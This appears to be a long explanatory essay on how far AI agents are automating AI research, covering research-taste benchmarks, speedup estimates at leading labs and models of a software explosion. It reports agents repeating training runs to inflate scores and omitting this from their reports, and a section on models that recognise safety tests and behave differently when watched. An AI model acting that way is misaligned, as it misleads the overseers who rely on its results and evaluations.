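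Predicting results would help with this choice, since a researcher who knows how an experiment will turn out needn't run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. The best models' errors are now about halfway between the error from guessing that the score will stay the same and the minimum that random variation allows. At the current rate, models would take until October 2030 to close 90 per cent of that gap. Training specifically for prediction might speed this up. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes small models trained to predict which of two research ideas will do better on a benchmark.

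### Interpreting results

If a researcher trains the same model twice with different random starting values, the two scores will differ slightly. An improvement smaller than that difference may be luck. In the attempts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

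In Owen and Bye's test, agents tried to match a recent human invention. Two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were making little progress, so they repeated almost identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report didn't mention them at all. The agents' logs show that both models recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores, so teaching them more statistics wouldn't fully solve the problem. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves.

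Agents also make the opposite mistake of abandoning good ideas because of bad evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' manuscripts and firmly rejected both.

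The human reviewers were impressed by some of the directions the agents proposed. But the agents quickly dropped those directions after trying them on poor or artificial data, and gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of changing the research, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half their budget for AI use unspent.

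Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the manuscripts and may have preferred their own approach. But a second model running in a different agent program failed in the same ways, and the reviewers' preferences can't easily explain why an agent abandoned a promising idea on the first day.

### Picking a problem

Testing whether a model can pick good problems is harder, because it may take years to find out whether a problem was worth working on. Most tests therefore compare the model's choices with those of experienced researchers.

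*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' preferences with those of an experienced AI safety researcher, using 92 pairs of safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. Most of the models did no better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction.

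The human figure comes from carefully selected pairs of proposals. Ten safety researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in twos and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs where a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. So researchers have a clear advantage over models, but only on pairs that at least one of them found easy to judge. On a typical pair, two researchers may agree hardly more often than they would by chance.

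Part of the models' problem may be easy to fix. Opus 4.6 wrote each proposal in response to a question, and the models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered it. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it did worse than chance on the other 18. Its overall score also rose with more reasoning, from 48 per cent at the lowest setting to 60 per cent at the highest.

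TASTE measures agreement with researchers, so a model would lose points for correctly predicting the success of an unfashionable idea. Nobody has carried out the proposals to find out which were better.

Political scientists Andy Hall and Andy Myers built SnyderBench, a test that separates the choice of question from the design of the study. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), they showed 19 models summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, then asked the models to propose studies of American politics. Graders compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach them more about something important.

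GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9 per cent of the time. The results changed abruptly in 2026, and nearly all the leading models released since January have produced better designs than those in his published work. These models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which some accident of history or law affects one group but not a similar one. But the graders still mostly found Snyder's questions more valuable.

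The human graders, doctoral students in American politics, didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers therefore suggest that question quality in their field may not be a meaningful target for AI. Perhaps researchers partly value a question because of who asks it, although this can't have directly influenced graders who didn't know the author. If experts can't agree on what a good question is, it is hard to train a model to ask one.

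Studies of AI research itself give slightly different results. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. The team then measured how well the proposals matched papers published in 2026. The proposals matched these papers only 18 per cent as well as the papers matched each other. The models often chose the same problems as the human researchers, but seldom the same concrete approaches.

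This seems to contradict SnyderBench, where the models' approaches were better than their questions. One reason may be that Zhong and colleagues tested several small, cheap models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, while Hall and Myers tested models up to Claude Fable 5.2. The two tests also had different standards, since working on the same problem as other researchers is easier than choosing a question that experts find more valuable than Snyder's.

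An original proposal may match nothing that people publish, so a low match isn't always a bad sign. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The AI proposals that matched no human paper got the worst ratings, so most of them were probably weak, though the experts could have been wrong about a few.

### The next step in an investigation

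Research also involves many smaller choices, such as what to check next when a training run keeps crashing. Anthropic tested models on such choices using sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude. It found 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. The models were given only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which had access to the rest of the session, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

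Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview had better judgement than the researcher. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so many other steps would have looked better in hindsight.

In a footnote, Anthropic reports the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice. The models' suggestions were better in only about 20 per cent of these cases. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model with these two success rates would beat the researcher about 42 per cent of the time. It would reach 50 per cent only if researchers went astray in about two-thirds of their decisions, which seems unlikely at a leading AI company.

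The comparison between models is more useful, since all were tested on the same 129 moments. A gain of 13 points in five months is good evidence of progress, although with so few cases, some of it could be luck. The judge may also favour suggestions from models like itself.

### Inspiration and perspiration

Anthropic argues that AI may not need great research taste to speed up its own development. Ideas like the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and Claude is already good at this kind of work. Anthropic cites Edison's remark that genius is 1 per cent inspiration and 99 per cent perspiration, and says AI is automating more and more of the perspiration.

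The TasteVal results partly support this. The experts made their progress by combining and adjusting known methods, and models can now do that more efficiently. Anthropic also points out that if people mostly set directions while Claude does the rest, each person can direct far more work. That division of work would fit OpenAI's records, in which agents rarely do high-level planning.

But much of research falls between rare insight and routine labour. The method in Owen and Bye's test, a new way for a model to learn from its own mistakes, was an ordinary advance from a single recent paper. It was far less important than the Transformer, yet the agents still fell far short of it. Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training couldn't fully match it either. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed because they abandoned promising ideas too soon and kept working on poor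 ones, not because they lacked a great idea. Incremental research involves many such decisions about which ideas to pursue.

Incremental research could also run out of improvements to make. If each major idea allows a limited number of smaller improvements, faster incremental research will use them up sooner, and progress will depend even more on the next major idea. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the trend on TasteVal may slow if further gains require novel ideas. Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to bring quick gains on work with a clear score, such as making models more efficient, but don't expect this to lead to explosive progress.

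Anthropic's argument is strongest as a claim about the next few years, when plenty of incremental improvements probably remain. Anthropic also replies to critics that taste may be another skill that models lack for a while and then learn, like explaining why a joke is funny, which AI systems used to be bad at. Study design on SnyderBench improved suddenly in this way, but so far there has been no similar jump in choosing questions.

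### Whether safety research will be automated later

If AI learns fastest where a program can score its work, it may automate research that makes models more capable before research that makes them safe. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, gives three reasons to expect this:

- Capability research has clear measures of success, such as the share of coding problems a model solves. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are much harder to define and score.
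- A model that recognises a safety test can behave well during the test and differently afterwards.
- Safety research has to answer conceptual questions, such as what it means for a system to be aligned, or what it should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

The second reason is the most distinctive. Agents can cheat on capability tests too, but researchers can usually expose this by running the test again on fresh data. A model that knows it is being tested can hide bad behaviour, though knowing this won't help it solve a hard problem. New test questions won't expose the behaviour if the model recognises those as tests too. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, in which measurements of the model's internal activity suggested that it was aware of being tested in 29 per cent of cases, though it mentioned this in only about 1 per cent.

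Some safety problems have a clear score, such as the one agents worked on so successfully in Anthropic's automated alignment study. Making models resist malicious prompts, one of the areas TasteVal covers, is also safety work. So agents can already speed up some safety research, and the delay should mainly affect questions with no reliable score, such as whether a model is deceiving its developers or what risks a future system will pose.

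Capability research has similar gaps, because someone still has to choose which capability to improve and how. Fable 5's 60 per cent on TASTE and Opus 5.5's 2.3 on TasteVal do not prove that AI is worse at safety research, because models judge proposals in TASTE but try to improve a score in TasteVal. The models also did badly when Zhong and colleagues tested proposals in other areas of AI research. A fair comparison would have the same models judge safety and capability proposals under the same rules.

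Even so, the gap could matter a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that agents can do 80 per cent of the hours in capability research but only 40 per cent in safety research. With the same number of people supplying the remaining hours, capability research could grow to five times its original size and safety research to only 1.7 times. A company could compensate by moving people from capability to safety work, if it were willing to accept slower capability progress.

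Automated safety research also has a circular problem. Agents may soon produce far more research than people can read, so companies would need other AI systems to check it. Lermen points out that these checkers would themselves have to be reliable and aligned, and safety research has yet to produce such systems.

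## How much faster research has become

The fivefold growth in that example is the maximum, because it assumes that agents instantly finish work that used to take 80 per cent of the hours. In practice, agents take time, people check the results, and experiments are delayed until chips are available. A company can therefore use far more AI than it did last year while its models improve only slightly faster.

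The table separates four quantities that people often confuse, with figures for an invented company.

| Quantity | What it measures | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI activity | How much agents run, in hours or dollars | 10 times |
| Output per person | How much code, or how many experiments, each researcher produces | 3 times |
| Research speedup | How many times faster research progresses with AI than it would without | 1.5 times |
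| Rate of AI progress | How quickly the company's models improve, for any reason | 1.25 times |

This company's agents run ten times as long, but many of their attempts fail, so each researcher completes only three times as many experiments. Most of the extra experiments test less promising ideas, so researchers find improvements only 1.5 times as fast. Before the change, half of the company's progress came from research and half from larger training runs. The training runs are still growing at the same pace, so the models improve (1.5 + 1)/2 = 1.25 times as fast.

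The last quantity can also rise without help from AI. If the company bought chips faster, its models would improve faster even with no change in how its researchers worked.

### The limit set by unautomated work

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours. AI doesn't speed up the 20 hours people spend deciding what to test and arguing about the results, but it makes the other 80 hours of work go ten times faster, so that work now takes 8 hours. The whole project then takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster.

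In general, let s be the share of the original time that AI doesn't speed up, and let k be how many times faster the rest goes. The new time, as a fraction of the old, is s + (1−s)/k, so

speedup = 1 / (s + (1−s)/k)

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/s. With s = 0.2, the speedup never exceeds 5, however fast the agents become. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors.

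| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80 per cent | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95 per cent | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

The total speedup more than doubles if AI makes 95 per cent of the work 100 times faster instead of 10 times faster, but the same improvement hardly helps if AI speeds up only half the work.

Time spent checking the agents' work also reduces the speedup. If people spend 10 extra hours on review, the project takes 38 hours instead of 28, and the speedup falls from 3.6 to 2.6.

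### When people move to the remaining tasks

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines so as to make the fastest possible progress. Three things determine how much AI helps:

- γ, the share of research tasks that machines do;
- C, how much more work a dollar buys from machines than from people on those tasks;
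- θ, a negative number that sets how strict the bottlenecks are. The further it is below zero, the less extra work on one task can make up for too little on another.

Jones's main result can be rearranged to compare this laboratory with one that has no machines:

speedup = [(1−γ) + γ·C^(−a)]^(−1/a), where a = θ/(θ−1)

With the strictest bottlenecks, a equals 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one, with 1−γ in place of s and C in place of k. With γ = 0.8 and C = 10, the speedup is again 3.6. With looser bottlenecks (θ = −1), the same AI gives a speedup of 4.9, and the maximum speedup rises from 5 to 25.

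Suppose a team of ten has two people who choose experiments and interpret results and eight who build and run them. Agents make building and running ten times faster. If everyone keeps the same job and faster building can't substitute for choosing and interpreting, the team completes no more projects than before, because the two people who choose and interpret work no faster. If people instead change jobs until neither group has to wait for the other, about seven choose and interpret, three build and run experiments with agents, and the team completes 3.6 times as many projects. So the simple formula already assumes that people move to the remaining work.

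Looser bottlenecks help further because an abundant input can partly make up for a scarce one. For example, a team that can run far more experiments doesn't need to choose each one as carefully.

Jones assumes for simplicity that people are equally productive at every task. In a real laboratory, a good engineer may have poor research taste, and seven people choosing experiments may keep proposing the same ones. Moving people between tasks would then help less than it does in the model.

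The model also shows why AI has to take on more tasks as well as get better at its current ones. A small improvement in AI raises the pace of research in proportion to the machines' share of the budget. In the strict case with C = 10, machines get 29 per cent of the budget, so making them 1 per cent more productive speeds up research by 0.29 per cent. At C = 100 they get only 4 per cent, and the same improvement adds 0.04 per cent. Taking over more tasks raises the machines' share again, but a large share isn't enough on its own. AI that did 95 per cent of the tasks at only 1.2 times people's productivity per dollar would speed up research by less than a fifth.

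### What researchers say about their own speed

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could have without AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes extra work they took on because AI made it easy. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, but finds the overall claim plausible.

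If the strict formula applies, a fourfold gain is possible only when AI speeds up more than three-quarters of the work. The respondents also had to imagine doing their current jobs without AI, which some may hardly remember doing.

Anthropic had used an earlier staff survey in its February risk report to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the survey was little evidence either way, although it agreed for other reasons that the risk was very low. The March poll's larger sample probably made it less vulnerable to chance, but wouldn't correct a misjudgement that most respondents shared.

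People also report larger gains in speed than in value. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. Someone who can make charts three times as fast may make three times as many, and the extra ones will usually matter less than the first. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR suspects even these figures are too high.

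In a METR note, Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to avoid relying on self-reports by starting from the eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic. He argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher achieves, but others at METR disagree.

A comment on Kwa's argument shows how much depends on that condition. If researchers spent half their time on work other than coding, and that work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could at most double the amount of useful code. So either the bottleneck is less strict, or much of the new code is longer or less useful than the old.

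### Activity at OpenAI

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measures activity. It equals 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The total adds up the time of all agents running at once, including those that other agents start.

An agent that keeps retrying a hopeless approach adds to this total without advancing any research. But an agent often does more in an hour than a person would, so the ratio could also understate the work done. The Rundown AI adds that OpenAI's count of researchers includes people in research support roles.

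The growth in agent use is easier to interpret than its level. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. The programmer Simon Willison describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents was near zero in February, about $50 in April, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. The twelvefold rise from April to late August shows that researchers found agents worth using much more, but they probably didn't get twelve times as much research done. Spending also rises when people switch to more expensive models.

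The number of experiments per researcher comes closer to measuring output. In mid-August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it, according to Fortune (2026). But a researcher who splits one large experiment into four small ones quadruples the count, and most experiments fail, as they did for Karpathy's agent. Estimating a research speedup from this record would require knowing how many of the new experiments improved a model.

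### METR's trials with developers

A randomised trial can avoid some of these problems, because it compares similar tasks with and without AI. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks from their own projects. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

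That result is now dated, because it concerns the tools of early 2025, and it covers only developers who knew their code very well. In August 2025, METR started a larger trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial spent 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, a speedup of about 1.2 times. The new recruits spent only 4 per cent less time. Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

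METR considers the new data unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks in case METR told them to do them without AI. One developer said he avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. One did none of the tasks that METR had said to do without AI.

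All of this left out the tasks and people that AI helps most, so the true speedup was probably larger than METR measured. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have driven more people away. Developers who ran several agents at once and worked on something else in the meantime also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

These trials can't establish how much AI speeds up research at leading companies in late 2026. In the first, METR found that developers' estimates of their own speedup can be quite unreliable, which is a reason to be careful with polls. The second shows that a good control group is becoming hard to find.

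### The pace at Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how fast a company's models are improving, rather than looking at individual tasks. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" requires models to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI to be a plausible cause.

In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section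 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. Its system card, the safety document that Anthropic publishes with a model, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which left open whether Anthropic had reached a factor of two.

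METR sent a small team to Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, compute and staffing. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thought that other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

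The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

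The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR suggests two possible reasons. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make Anthropic's recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.4 would be too low. An estimate of 1.9 almost reaches Anthropic's threshold, but 1.4 is well short of it.

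Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers. METR accepts no payment from the companies it assesses (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), so its judgement deserves some trust even without the data. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

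### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger speedup of the researchers themselves. She took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

Models improve because companies train them with more compute and because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast for overall progress to become twice as fast, because (3 + 1)/2 = 2.

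Algorithmic progress needs both researchers and compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experimental compute. In this model, tripling progress with the same compute takes nine times as much labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months researchers need a larger speedup to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that they now need a speedup of about tenfold, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report one of about twelvefold from the company's internal models.

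The result is very sensitive to the starting figure. The next table applies the first two steps to METR's range of estimates, assuming that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall pace of progress | Required pace of algorithmic progress | Required speedup of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
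| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

If the pace has risen 1.4 times, the required speedup is close to what Anthropic's staff estimated in March. If it has risen 1.9 times, the required speedup is about tenfold, roughly twice the staff's estimate. That may be possible, since staff had better models by October, but it is hard to believe. Under the strict formula, AI would have to speed up more than nine-tenths of everything researchers used to do, including reading, discussion and planning.

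AI might also speed up research by getting more out of each hour of chip time. In Cotra's model, doubling that efficiency halves the labour speedup needed to double progress, from nine times to four and a half. The TasteVal results suggest that the newest models can make experiments more efficient in this way, so progress at Anthropic could double with researchers who are, say, five times faster.

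### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

Capability indices depend on which benchmarks they include. OpenAI has published a simpler measure, which shows how well each model predicts text after pretraining. Developers test the model on text that they kept out of training and calculate its loss:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first fragment, p₂ is the probability it gave to the correct second fragment, and so on. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct fragment a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing at random among four options.

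In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from this ability to predict. He published the company's record so that developers could start to agree on shared safety standards. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's own code.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fit two straight lines to the record. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The slower rate raises the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct fragment of text by about 2 per cent a year, and the faster rate raises it by about 17 per cent. The faster rate is estimated from less than a year of models.

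This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 predicted text hardly better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable, mainly because of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and doesn't affect this measure. According to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The slow early rate therefore leaves out most of the progress of those years, which makes the later rate look more dramatic by comparison.

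Broader capability indices also show no such break for OpenAI. To explain this, METR offers the hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work on a problem, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model could be much better at prediction but gain less from long reasoning, which would keep its benchmark scores on the old trend.

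The measurements also have faults. OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is a small sample. When it introduced GPT-4o, it changed how its models divide text into fragments, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the record may not correct for this. That change came long before 2026, so it can't have caused the break, but it could have distorted the earlier slope. Newer models may also have learned from more code that resembles OpenAI's own, which would lower their loss on this test more than on other text.

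### AI labour or other causes

Even if the break is real, more compute, better data or more staff could have caused it. OpenAI had far more compute at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, and a larger training run lowers the loss without any new ideas. To separate these causes, an outsider would need to know how much compute and data went into each of the 13 models.

Widespread use of agents can't explain why the loss began to fall faster at METR's break in February 2026. The median OpenAI researcher was spending almost nothing on agents then, and the agents' total running time didn't overtake the staff's working hours until at least June. A few heavy users could have made a difference before use became widespread.

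*gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, proposes a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. The post suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ideas from human researchers at once, and then used its spare compute for a quick series of larger training runs. Its author considers this the default explanation unless someone finds a better one. This explanation fits the start of the break better than automated research does.

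This explanation fits Anthropic less well, because METR examined compute and staffing there directly and still attributed most of the current pace to AI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, shows Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. But the two companies may have sped up for different reasons, and METR's figure of 80 per cent is a guess based largely on evidence that the public can't see.

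AI labour is a more plausible cause of OpenAI's progress since June than of its earlier progress, because agents were doing much more of the work by then. The next few models should help show whether agents are speeding up the research or OpenAI was mostly catching up on pretraining. If it was mostly catching up, its pretraining loss should fall more slowly once it has used up its stock of ideas and spare compute. It would be much stronger evidence for a speedup from agents if the loss kept falling as steeply without faster growth in compute.

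## Whether automated research speeds itself up

If AI doubles the speed of a company's research, the company's next AI model will arrive sooner. The gain compounds only if that model speeds up research again, by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Economists had already modeled this balance for ordinary innovation, and several teams have recently applied those models to AI.

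Most of this work concerns software, which here means everything that improves an AI system apart from more or better chips: algorithms, training methods, data and the programs that turn models into agents. A company can use a better training method on the chips it already has, without waiting for new ones to be designed and manufactured, so an acceleration driven by software alone could be especially fast.

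### A model of the feedback

Let A be the quality of a company's AI software, measured so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much useful work. Let L be research labour. In the simplest model,

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. With λ = 0.6, doubling the staff raises the growth rate by about 52 per cent instead of 100, because some of the new people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5 and a constant staff, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent. A company with only human researchers therefore has to keep hiring to maintain its pace.

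Now let AI supply the labour. Software that is twice as good runs twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so L rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller. With λ = 0.6, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 1.07 if β is 0.5, and by 0.81 if β is 0.9. The table shows how many times A doubles if the first doubling takes six months.

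| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 (accelerating) | 2.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| β = 0.6 (steady) | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| β = 0.9 (slowing) | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 |

After a year, the three cases are almost the same. After five, the software is about 65,000 times as good in the accelerating case and 54 times as good in the slowing one. If the formula continued to hold, the software in the accelerating case would become infinitely good after about seven and a half years. That is impossible, so β would have to rise or λ fall before then, for example as the software approached the physical limits of the chips.

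Progress can be fast even while it is slowing. When a company first automates all of its research, L jumps, because the chips that trained the model can run a huge number of copies of it. Forethought gives an example in which the first doubling of software takes a month and each later one takes 35 per cent longer than the one before. The software still improves about thirtyfold in just under a year.

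### Estimates from past progress

λ and β are hard to measure separately, but only their ratio decides whether progress accelerates. This ratio, r = λ/β, is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

Researchers can estimate r before anyone has automated AI research. In the formula, progress is steady only when the benefit of a growing staff exactly cancels the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of L must equal β times the growth rate of A. r is therefore the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research labour. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this comparison the conventional test, but argues that limits on how much research can happen in parallel could delay an explosion.

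Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the test in their 2025 report for Forethought, mostly using Epoch AI's estimates for particular fields.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

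Of the fields Epoch AI studied, Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant to leading AI systems. Its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so even there the data don't rule out a slowdown. The last figure, for the median class of algorithms, is very rough. It divides their 28 per cent yearly improvement by the 7 per cent yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

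They then adjusted the estimates by judgement. Including the gains from better post-training and faster ways of running models, on top of those from better training algorithms, might double r. Including new abilities, which measures of efficiency mostly don't capture, might double it again. Their best guess was therefore 1 to 4. They lowered this range to 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because researchers made all this progress while their supply of compute was growing.

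These adjustments affect the estimates more than most of the data do. The two upward ones could together quadruple the estimate for image recognition, and the downward one halves the range. Eth and Davidson call a software explosion "at least decently likely" if nobody intervenes, but a range of 0.5 to 2 is consistent with either an explosion or none.

### Why more copies aren't enough

If software quality is measured by a single number, one better researcher is equivalent to some larger number of worse ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that a large enough group of first-year computer science students could then do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research AI does with a given amount of compute, from capability, which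 is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

Automated research speeds itself up only if AI's capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace, as in Amdahl's law. Capability gains alone would leave the same amount of AI labour to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates that AI's efficiency, the work it can do with a given amount of compute, has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the natural logarithms of these growth rates, 0.92 by 0.86, gives a return of 1.07. Each doubling of total research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling.

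Tadepalli estimates the capability return from METR's time horizons and task lengths. If research tasks have a similar spread of lengths, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli removes the part of the trend that comes from more compute and gets a return of 3.45, far above 1. METR's tasks may be a poor guide to real research, as Naam's comparison with OpenAI's data suggests. But the return would fall below 1 only if time horizons on real research grew less than a third as fast as they do on METR's tasks.

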